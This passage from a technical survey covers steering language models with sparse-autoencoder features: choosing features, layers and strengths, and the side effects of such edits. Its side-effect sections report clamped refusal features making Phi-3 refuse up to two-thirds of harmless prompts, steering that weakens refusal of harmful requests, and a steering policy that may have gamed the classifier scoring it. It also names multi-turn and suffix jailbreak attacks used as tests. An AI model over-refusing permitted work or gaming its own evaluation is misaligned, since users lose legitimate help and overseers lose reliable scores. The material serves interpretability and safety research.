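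The edits in both directions changed the output as the interpretation predicted, which supports the interpretation more strongly than a change in one direction would. Still, these are individual examples, and a large clamp can have many effects at once. Showing that a feature contributes to a behaviour in normal operation also requires removing the feature and checking whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

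McKenzie and colleagues ran such a removal test on the recoveries of Llama-3.3-70B. They found 26 candidate features whose activation differed depending on whether a prompt was paired with its proper answer or with an answer to another question. Setting all 26 to zero during steered generation reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. The share of successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, a drop of about 50 answers in nearly 4,900. The first attempts scored about the same as before, so the removal had not simply weakened the steering or made the model worse.

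Delisle and Tan showed that zeroing an SAE feature can disturb the model whatever the feature represents, so a test like this needs a comparison with random features. McKenzie and colleagues zeroed three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly as the candidates. The recovery rate was 4.2%, slightly higher than with no features removed, but the difference was within the margin of error. Because they had used the original 38 prompts to find the candidate features, they also repeated the main test on 20 new prompts. Recoveries made up 5.0% of answers to the new prompts, and removing the candidate features reduced that rate by 30% to 45%.

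The set as a whole therefore contributes to recovery, although most recoveries happen without it. It is much less clear what the individual features represent. About half of them were more active on on-topic text than on off-topic text, and zeroing either half reduced recoveries by a similar amount. McKenzie and colleagues had not predicted this, and they stopped calling the features "off-topic detectors" in the paper's text.

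## Choosing the feature, the layer and the strength

People usually find a feature for steering by searching the labels on a site such as Neuronpedia. These labels describe the texts that activate a feature, but strengthening a feature that activates on a concept does not necessarily make the model write about that concept. Even a good feature works only within a limited range of strengths, which depends on the layer and the prompt.

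### Features that detect and features that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 9508 at layer 8 activates on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it while the model continued "She saw a" made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature evidently carries information about the word just read, which later layers use to predict what comes next. By contrast, moderately amplifying feature 8827 at layer 22 made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, and strongly amplifying it made the model just repeat "hair".

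To separate the two kinds, Arad and colleagues first find the tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. They use the logit lens, which multiplies the normalised direction by the unembedding matrix, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list.

The *output score* requires an edit. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and look at the highest-ranked token from the list. With r as that token's rank, p as its probability and |V| as the vocabulary size, they compute

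P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(with the edit) − P(without it)

For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the probability of one of the feature's own words after the edit. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did could steer the model towards a neighbouring word instead of the intended one. For example, a feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model repeat "lenses".

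A low output score is weaker evidence against a feature in a middle layer than in a late one. The score covers only the next token, and only tokens identified by applying the unembedding matrix directly to the feature's direction. A middle-layer feature might change the subject of a whole answer through its effect on later layers without making any particular next word likely.

### What selection gains

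In a first test, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 neutral openings by 20 tokens each and counted how many of those tokens were on the feature's list. The average rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 across all features to between 1.1 and 1.4 across those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did not raise it significantly. But the test is nearly circular, because it counts the same tokens that raise the output score.

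AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge looks for the concept in the label. These are the average overall scores for Gemma 2 9B, out of 2, when Arad and colleagues kept only features above a given output score:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

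Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered features with the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had published. In Arad and colleagues' own experiment, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

Even before filtering, Arad and colleagues' features scored much higher than those of Wu and colleagues. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. Their scoring method probably contributed too, because they averaged each criterion over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean, while Wu and colleagues describe a harmonic mean for each answer. Averaging first can never give a lower result, because a zero on one criterion no longer cancels an answer's points on the others. The filtered scores therefore can't be compared directly with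 AxBench's scores for fine-tuning and ReFT-r1.

Filtering out a feature also removes its concept, so the filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the averages for the competing methods cover every concept. For someone who wants one particular concept, the output score mainly predicts whether a candidate feature is worth trying. This check is still useful because it takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor.

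### Interpretability as a guide to steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they ran AxBench's procedure on 100 features per SAE.

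Kendall's τ between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298. This statistic is the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among those with many active features.

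Wang and colleagues also propose a new way to select features. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. In the version they recommend, confidence depends only on the most probable token:

ΔC = log p_max(without the edit) − log p_max(with it)

If the top token's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, ΔC is 1.39. Features with a large change in either direction are kept. Unlike the output score, ΔC doesn't depend on which token becomes more or less likely, so it can't show whether a feature promotes the right concept.

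| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an advantage of 52.52% over the output score, but this is the difference in percentage points between two average gains, each relative to no selection. The scores in the table are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than with the output score. The claim that the new measure is better for every SAE architecture is also too strong, since the output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which favours subsets that did well by chance.

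After this selection, τ fell to 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22), so an SAE's interpretability score did not reliably indicate how well its best features would steer. This is not very surprising, because the score tests only what activates a feature.

Trying a feature at one strength doesn't fully test its label either. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that activates when the model disclaims human experience, as in "as an AI, I…". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of 500, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. At 1,000 the disclaimers were gone, although the label implies that amplifying the feature should produce more of them. Steering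 a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B at a strength of −200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the context in which the feature is active, not what the direction causes. They recommend testing each feature over a range of strengths, together with related features, and against random directions that distort the activations by the same amount.

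### Which layer

Most researchers steer somewhere in the middle of the network. The usual argument is that early features respond to particular input words and late ones promote particular output words, so abstract concepts should lie in between. Arad and colleagues' measurements support this description of early and late features. They don't show that middle layers steer best, because the output score tends to be higher in late layers.

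The AxBench scores don't consistently favor earlier or later layers. In Arad and colleagues' experiment, layer 31 of 42 scored higher than layer 20 when they used every feature, but layer 20 scored higher when they applied the strictest filter. Fewer features seem to steer well at layer 20, but those that do seem to steer better than the good ones at layer 31. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, SAE features scored slightly higher at the earlier of the two layers in both models.

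The best layer also depends on the task. In the reinforcement learning experiments described below, the layers chosen in Gemma 2 2B ranged from 5 for questions about social bias to 24 and 25 for two tests of general knowledge. Steering towards a new concept will therefore probably require testing several layers and retuning the strength at each one, since activation vectors usually get longer in later layers.

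### The Eiffel Tower experiment

The attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used the Eiffel Tower as its concept. Neuronpedia had SAEs for seven of the model's 32 layers, and a search found Eiffel Tower features in all seven. The author began at layer 15, near the middle, where only feature 21576 clearly referred to the tower. The feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data was 4.77.

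In first trials on Neuronpedia, the right strength depended heavily on the prompt. Asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. Asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but mentioned the tower at 11. Above 20, nearly every answer was gibberish.

The author then added the feature's decoder direction over a range of strengths, using 50 prompts and answers of up to 256 tokens. An open model, GPT-OSS, judged concept inclusion, instruction following and fluency on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. The typical activation norm at layer 15 was about 15, and the results fell into three ranges:

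- Well below half the norm, the model answered almost as it did without steering and never mentioned the tower.
- Around half the norm, or about 7.5, references to the tower appeared, and fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly.
- At higher strengths, the text collapsed into patterns such as "E E E E", and references to the tower disappeared as well.

No strength in this sweep gave both reliable references to the tower and fluent text. The final evaluation used the best strength on 400 new prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Concept inclusion averaged 1.03, instruction following 1.35 and fluency 0.78. The overall score averaged 0.44, while an unsteered model told to mention the tower in every response scored 1.67.

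The harmonic mean of the three averages is 1.00, but the overall score is much lower because the harmonic mean is taken for each answer before averaging. Since an answer scores either 0 or at least 1, at least 56% of the steered answers must have failed at least one criterion completely. Steered answers thus did much better on each criterion separately than on all three together.

Repetition caused much of the loss. In the steered answers, 27% of three-word sequences were repeats, and the author considers anything above about 20% a problem in short answers. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 and penalising tokens that had already appeared made the text more fluent without reducing references to the tower. Wu and colleagues did not use this kind of penalty in AxBench because it doesn't reflect how people normally use models.

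The author also tested whether several features would work better than one. Of 19 Eiffel Tower features, eight were in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Trying every combination of strengths for these eight would have taken far too many runs, so the author used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the scores measured so far and uses it to choose the next combination to test. It suits this problem because each test is slow and the scores are noisy.

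Steering two or eight features improved the overall score only marginally. Fluency and instruction following rose a little, while concept inclusion fell slightly. The features may have been redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 shared several top-activating texts, or the search may have missed the best combination. These results give little support to Templeton and colleagues' suggestion that using a group of related features would permit gentler clamping, although a test of one concept in one model can't rule it out.

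### Units of strength

The experiment left a puzzle. Templeton and colleagues clamped features to 5 or 10 times their maximum and still got coherent answers, whereas the equivalent strengths of about 24 and 48 destroyed Llama's text. Converting the strengths into shares of the activation norm shows how different these edits are:

| Strength | Multiple of the feature's maximum (4.77) | Multiple of the activation norm (about 15) |
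|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 48 | 10 | 3.2 |

Adding a perpendicular vector 3.2 times the activation's norm leaves the rest of the activation at only 30% of its former size after normalisation. A feature whose maximum is 5% of the norm reaches only half the norm when set to 10 times that maximum. Such differences might explain why Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated such high multiples, although the model's size and its SAE could also have mattered.

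AxBench sets the strength as a factor times the feature's maximum activation. This adapts to the feature's range, but the same factor can still be mild for one feature and destructive for another. Arad and colleagues instead multiply the factor by the largest value of any feature in the current activation, so the strength adapts to the input.

The activation norm is probably the best starting point for comparing strengths across layers and models. In Llama 3.1 8B it grew roughly in line with the layer number, so the search in the Eiffel Tower experiment covered strengths between zero and the layer number. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average norms of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B at the layers they steered, so they tested strengths up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A strength of 10, the maximum for Llama, would have been negligible for Qwen.

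The average norm also depends on which tokens are included. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen averaged over the prompt, including the special tokens that mark up the chat, and a strength of 1,000 was 63% of that average. On the generated tokens, Qwen's average norm was only about 840, so the same strength exceeded it. It is better to measure the norm on ordinary answer tokens and leave out the first token of the text.

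Automatic checks can also make a strength look safer than it is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where the usual checks for loops and answer length detected no degeneration, even though word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Anyone choosing a strength with such checks should also measure word variety and read some of the answers.

### Adding against clamping in tests

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping worked better than adding. At the same nominal strength, it produced more references to the tower without harming fluency or instruction following. AxBench, however, found that adding worked better for Gemma 2.

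The two experiments may not have tested the same operation. The published Eiffel Tower code uses projection clamping, which doesn't run the SAE's encoder. The main text of AxBench doesn't make clear which version of clamping produced its result. It describes clamping in general as setting activations "to a certain value along fixed directions", which also fits projection clamping, but it attributes the clamping in its comparison to Templeton and colleagues, who overwrote the feature's value.

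The experiments differ in other ways too. AxBench tested hundreds of concepts, chose features by their labels, and limited answers to 128 tokens. The Eiffel Tower experiment used one hand-picked feature, a different model and SAE, and answers four times as long. Longer answers might favour clamping, because a fixed delta keeps adding to a concept that the model's own text has already activated.

The comparison isn't fair just because both operations use the same nominal strength. Adding moves the activation x by α along the direction d, while projection clamping moves it by α − d·x. If d·x is usually negative, clamping pushes harder, and that alone could have produced more references to the tower. To separate the effect of the operation from that of its strength, one would have to find the best strength for each operation and then compare them on new prompts. Until someone does this for many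 concepts, there is no good reason to prefer either operation in general.

### Selecting features by success at a task

Searching by label doesn't work if the goal is a better score on a task, because nobody knows in advance which features help. One can instead record which features are active when the model succeeds. Some methods rank features by mutual information, a measure of how much a feature's activation reveals about the model's behaviour. According to *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), this can select more than 50 features in a single layer, many of them redundant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice across several tasks.

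Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, use ordinary correlation. The model first answers a set of questions, ideally about 4,000. For each answer, the program records a success score y and each feature's activation z_i on the generated tokens. If the answer has several tokens, z_i is the feature's highest value among them. The program then computes

r_i = Cov(z_i, y) / √(Var(z_i) · Var(y))

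c_i = average of z_i over the successful answers

The correlation r_i determines which features to use, and the coefficient c_i determines how strongly to add each one. During generation, the hook adds c_i d_i for every selected feature, starting at the last prompt token. The coefficients stay within each feature's normal range and need no tuning. For long answers such as mathematical solutions, Cho and colleagues compute the coefficients from average activations instead of peak activations, which were too large for stable steering.

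They tested three versions: the single feature with the highest correlation, the best feature from each layer, and a pruned set that keeps only the layers where steering improved results on validation data. The pruning matters because a feature can accompany success without causing it. In Gemma 2 2B, the average accuracies in percent were:

| Test | Unsteered | Single feature | One per layer | Pruned set |
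|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| BBQ (social bias, ambiguous questions) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

The gain on HarmBench is the largest, but it was measured on only 108 samples and varied a lot between runs. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 2.4% to 21.9% in a run with the standard coefficients, although the paper's text says they remained low. Doubling the coefficients made the model collapse.

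Much of the gain on MMLU may come from answering in the expected format. In one run, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, but an unsteered model that could only answer A, B, C or D reached 55.4%. Cho and colleagues argue that knowledge also improved, because steering with features unrelated to formatting still gave 55.1% on average. That is slightly below the unsteered model's score with restricted answers, so it doesn't show that the model knew more.

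In CorrSteer's control experiments, using random features reduced accuracy on MMLU to 6.3%, which the paper calls comparable to chance. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the edit must have stopped the model from giving valid answers. The control shows that steering with arbitrary features at many layers is harmful, but it is weaker evidence on whether correlation finds better features than other sensible methods. CorrSteer's advantage over one such method, mutual information, was mostly small compared with the variation between runs.

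On HarmBench, steering one feature in each layer worked far better than steering a single feature, unlike in the Eiffel Tower experiment. But the edits accumulate over about 25 layers, making the total change to the activations much larger, so the improvement could come from using several features, from the greater strength, or from both.

### Choosing a feature for each token

CorrSteer applies the same vector throughout an answer. The paper suggests this may be why arithmetic suffered, since different steps of a calculation may need different edits. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) instead trains a small network, called a policy, to pick a new feature for each generated token.

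The policy takes the residual stream at one layer as input and scores each of about 16,000 SAE features. The hook adds the decoder direction of the highest-scoring feature, multiplied by a fixed strength, and the model generates the next token. When the answer is complete, the program computes a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of choices that led to a higher reward than a second network, the critic, had estimated.

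To keep the policy from always choosing the same few features, the program restricts it at the start of each answer to a small set, such as features that are often active. During the answer, the program adds any feature that becomes active on its own.

The steering policy raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on BBQ's ambiguous questions, 7.7 on HarmBench, 3.3 on MMLU and 1.0 on GSM8K. As with CorrSteer, most of the MMLU gain came from answering in the right format. When both models could answer only with a valid letter or were otherwise matched, the policy's advantage shrank to 0.36 points. On HarmBench, the same classifier supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the policy may partly have learned to score well on that classifier.

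The trained policy did clearly better on BBQ than a simple rule of always amplifying the most active feature, but only slightly better on HarmBench. On BBQ, the policy reached 65.9%, while the rule gave 59.9%, slightly below the unsteered model. On HarmBench, the policy reached 49.1% and the rule 48.0%.

The policy is also specific to its task. One trained on MMLU lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 10.3 points. Each combination of task and layer needs its own training run of up to 5.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and the policy slows generation by 8% to 9%. When the strength also varied from token to token, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.7% to about 41%, probably because the policy had learned its choices at a fixed strength.

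Cho and colleagues acknowledge that methods that need less compute can match or exceed these scores. Someone who only wants a better score would therefore have little reason to train such a policy. They value the policy mainly for its record of which feature it chose at each token. Researchers can use that record to find places where two feature choices after the same text lead to different answers, one right and one wrong.

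### Single neurons as the unit to edit

All these methods assume that SAE features are the right things to choose among. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the reason for using them, claiming that most single neurons in large models are already interpretable. The newsletter thezvi quotes his preliminary estimate that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative activations of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some OpenAI employees called the work a historic advance, interpretability researchers reportedly reacted more coolly, and thezvi describes it as important but overstated. If the claim holds, a hook could edit an MLP neuron directly, with no autoencoder to train and no reconstruction error. But knowing what activates a neuron would not show what happens when someone increases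 its activation, so neurons would need the same tests of their effect on the output as SAE features do.

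## Off-target behaviour and its causes

An edit that produces the intended behaviour usually changes other behaviours too. Researchers have measured these changes mainly by running steered models on tests unrelated to the edit.

### Four kinds of harm

The side effects found so far fall into four groups:

- Incoherent text: the model repeats itself, drifts away from the question or loses its grammar, as in the Eiffel Tower sweep.
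- Lost ability on unrelated tasks: the text still reads well, but the model gets more answers wrong in subjects that have nothing to do with the edit.
- Changed attitudes or traits: the model becomes, for example, more biased, more flattering or more conservative, although nobody was trying to change that.
- Weakened safety behaviour: steering can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when it has another aim, as Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found in *SteeringSafety*.

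These harms need separate tests because one can be mistaken for another. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature in Llama 3.1 8B to an extreme value, the model's accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell to 1.7%, far below random guessing. A score that low reflects incoherent output, so it is weak evidence of what the model still knows.

Goyal and Daumé sort the tests by how close they are to the target behaviour. Tests of general specificity check fluency and unrelated abilities. Tests of control specificity check related behaviours, such as whether a model edited to refuse fewer harmless requests still refuses harmful ones. Tests of robustness repeat that check on unfamiliar inputs. Most early work on steering measured only general specificity, if it measured side effects at all.

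A good score on the target can hide a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The edit suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, a problem that an aggregate score did not show.

### Clamping a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In November 2024, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They gave the model one harmful request and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12, one at a time, and counted how many of 250 other prompts the model refused. Feature 22373 raised refusals of harmful prompts the most, so they used it for the main tests, clamped to either 10 or 12.

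The prompts came from two collections. Wild Guard contains harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written as role play or hypothetical scenarios. The harmless half of XSTest consists of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. In a third test, another model spent up to ten turns trying to talk Phi-3 Mini into a harmful answer. For comparison, the researchers also tried a system prompt, a standing instruction to behave responsibly. The results, in percent, were:

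| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
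| TruthfulQA accuracy (common misconceptions) | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy (arithmetic problems) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The clamp worked, but it also made the model refuse many harmless prompts and reduced its accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues describe a clamp value of 10 as the best balance, although at that value the model refused two in five harmless Wild Guard prompts. Raising the value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by 5 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 28 points, and halved accuracy on GSM8K. The system prompt left the ability scores almost unchanged and stopped more of the multi-turn attacks, but it made the model refuse more than half of XSTest's harmless questions.

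The researchers found no refusals in any of the three ability tests, so refusals did not cause the lower accuracy. Accuracy on MMLU fell in every category, including mathematics. Part of this drop may come from a bias toward option C, which the steered model chose far more often than the other letters, rather than from missing knowledge. That bias can't explain the lower accuracy on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number.

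Weaker clamping had much smaller side effects. With feature 22373 and a second refusal feature both clamped to 4, MMLU accuracy was 65.8% and GSM8K accuracy was 84.5%, slightly above the unsteered model's. These settings also cut the success rate of one type of automated attack, which appends a nonsensical string of characters to the request, from 53.8% to 13.0%. With both features clamped to 12, the model refused 90% of Wild Guard's harmless prompts, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 26%, about the level of guessing.

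### Separating the clamp from the reconstruction

Both changing the feature value and replacing the model's activations with the SAE's approximation could in principle cause these losses. The design separates the two fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues kept the reconstruction error term in the main experiments, so the unsteered model is the right baseline, and the differences in the table are due to the clamp.

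They also ran the model on SAE reconstructions with nothing clamped. It scored 66.5% on MMLU, 66.3% on TruthfulQA and 85.7% on GSM8K. This control must have left out the SAE's reconstruction error, since including it should have reproduced the original model's scores, apart from rounding and random sampling. The reconstruction lowered the MMLU score by only 2.3 points, compared with 33 points for clamping to 12, and the other two scores rose. The control covers only these three tests, so it doesn't show how the reconstruction alone would affect refusals.

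The design is less able to show why the clamp did harm. In another of the paper's experiments, clamping a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature. The steered model wrote about philosophy where it was irrelevant, followed instructions poorly and claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Because a feature unrelated to safety did as much damage, the researchers conclude from this experiment that the problem lies with feature steering in general, although the paper's abstract suggests that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general abilities.

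A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B had a similar result. Clamping one refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and of harmless ones from 3.1% to 11.9%. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1% on MMLU and from 78.9% to 60.7% on GSM8K. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions stayed at 8.0%, according to the paper's appendix. The main table lists 60.65% instead, but this is evidently the GSM8K figure entered twice.

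### Social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A month earlier, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined changes in attitudes. It used 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most related to social bias, political views or neutrality. They came from the same dictionary of 34 million features as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic added each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and ran every test on all of them.

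The model's abilities held up best at steering strengths between −5 and 5. Outside this range, accuracy fell sharply on both MMLU and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. Anthropic was surprised that nearly the same range applied to all 29 features. In one sample from Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024), the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse and turned up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, well outside the range, it ignored the sentence and wrote about women in elementary teaching.

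Steering also changed the model's attitudes within the safe range. Raising the strength of the gender bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily activate in texts about age. An edit can therefore pass an ability test and still change the model's attitudes, and the change can be larger on a related subject than on the one the edit targets.

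The results were similar for political questions. Over the same range, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature that activates on the idea of immigrants taking jobs raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points, while a feature labelled as political neutrality raised it by 24.

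Increasing the "multiple perspectives" or "neutrality and impartiality" feature tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, as the labels would suggest. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while accuracy on BBQ stayed steady. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

Small differences in these figures mean little, because Anthropic estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers per question. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not predict how the steered model would behave in conversation. But effects of 20 points or more are unlikely to be noise, and they show that a feature's label is a poor guide to its side effects.

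### Side effects across safety behaviours

The benchmark SteeringControl, which Siu and colleagues have since renamed SteeringSafety, measures such effects more systematically. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and added Gemma 2 2B for the version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They steered each model to refuse less, to show less bias or to hallucinate less (make up fewer facts or contradict a given text less often). They then measured how the model's other behaviours changed, using 18 datasets in all.

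None of the five methods uses an SAE, so the results apply to SAE features only by analogy. DIM and ACE compute a difference of means, then remove or reset the activation's component along that direction. Contrastive activation addition also computes a difference of means but adds it. PCA and LAT add directions along which the activations for contrasting prompts vary most.

To summarise the side effects, Siu and colleagues use the root mean square of the changes, which they call entanglement:

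E = √( (1/n) Σ (y_d' − y_d)² )

Here y_d and y_d' are the scores on dataset d before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target behaviour. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 points, E is 10, whereas the average change is 5. The values in percentage points, over all methods and models, were:

| Other behaviour | Steered to refuse less | Steered to hallucinate less | Steered to show less bias |
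|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

"Social behaviour" covers flattery, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation. This category was the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76% in single cases. Scores for simple moral dilemmas fell by up to 26%.

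Siu and colleagues classified 990 changes, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and the rest were zero. Harmful changes made up 84% of the sum of squared changes, so they were typically larger as well as more frequent. Improvements outweighed harms only when models were steered to refuse less, which on balance raised scores for honesty and factual accuracy.

The direction of a side effect could depend on both the model and the steering method. Steering against contradictions of a given text shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Shifts from hallucination steering reached 28% to the left and 25% to the right. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to make up fewer facts, PCA also reduced contradictions of the given text, while contrastive activation addition increased them. Steering Llama towards better moral judgement with two of the methods made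 it more biased. Side effects evidently can't be predicted from the target alone, so they have to be measured for each vector in each model.

The averages come from fairly mild edits, because Siu and colleagues discarded every combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

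### Side effects at equal effectiveness

A weak edit has few side effects because it does little, so a fair comparison has to consider how strongly each method produces the wanted behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues ran such a comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). Their benchmark, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including two ways of choosing an SAE feature, as well as prompting and fine-tuning. They tested the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2, mostly with AxBench-style topics as targets. Where a method has an adjustable strength, they varied it and recorded how the concept score and the side effects changed together.

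The side-effect tests cover language quality, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, resistance to attacks, bias and truthfulness. The side effect on each test is the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same questions. On both models, any activation-editing method that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did also had larger side effects overall. In general, stronger expression of the concept came with larger side effects. Among the activation-editing methods, those that train the edit on examples tended to give better results than those that compute a direction from activations or take one from an SAE.

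This extends SteeringSafety's finding of widespread side effects to SAE features and to harmless topics. Still, activation methods could reach higher concept scores than prompting, so they remain useful to someone willing to accept the side effects. One trained method raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. The ranking could change with other models, another layer (Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for every single-layer edit) or a different weighting of the side effects.

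When Yang and colleagues tested the edits on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instructions, the models often still expressed the concept, but their answers were less relevant and less fluent than with English prompts. A strength chosen on English prompts may therefore be too high for prompts in other languages.

### How a push spreads to other features

None of these benchmarks explains why side effects occur. O'Brien and colleagues describe their observations as entirely phenomenological. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the simplest explanation that fits their results but stress that their experiments don't test it.

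The basic idea is easiest to state for small edits. Let h be the residual stream at the edited position, and let φ_j(h) be the activation of some feature j at a later layer, written as a function of h. A hook adds αd_i, where d_i is the decoder direction of the feature being steered. Feature j then changes by

Δu_j = φ_j(h + αd_i) − φ_j(h) ≈ α∇φ_j(h)·d_i

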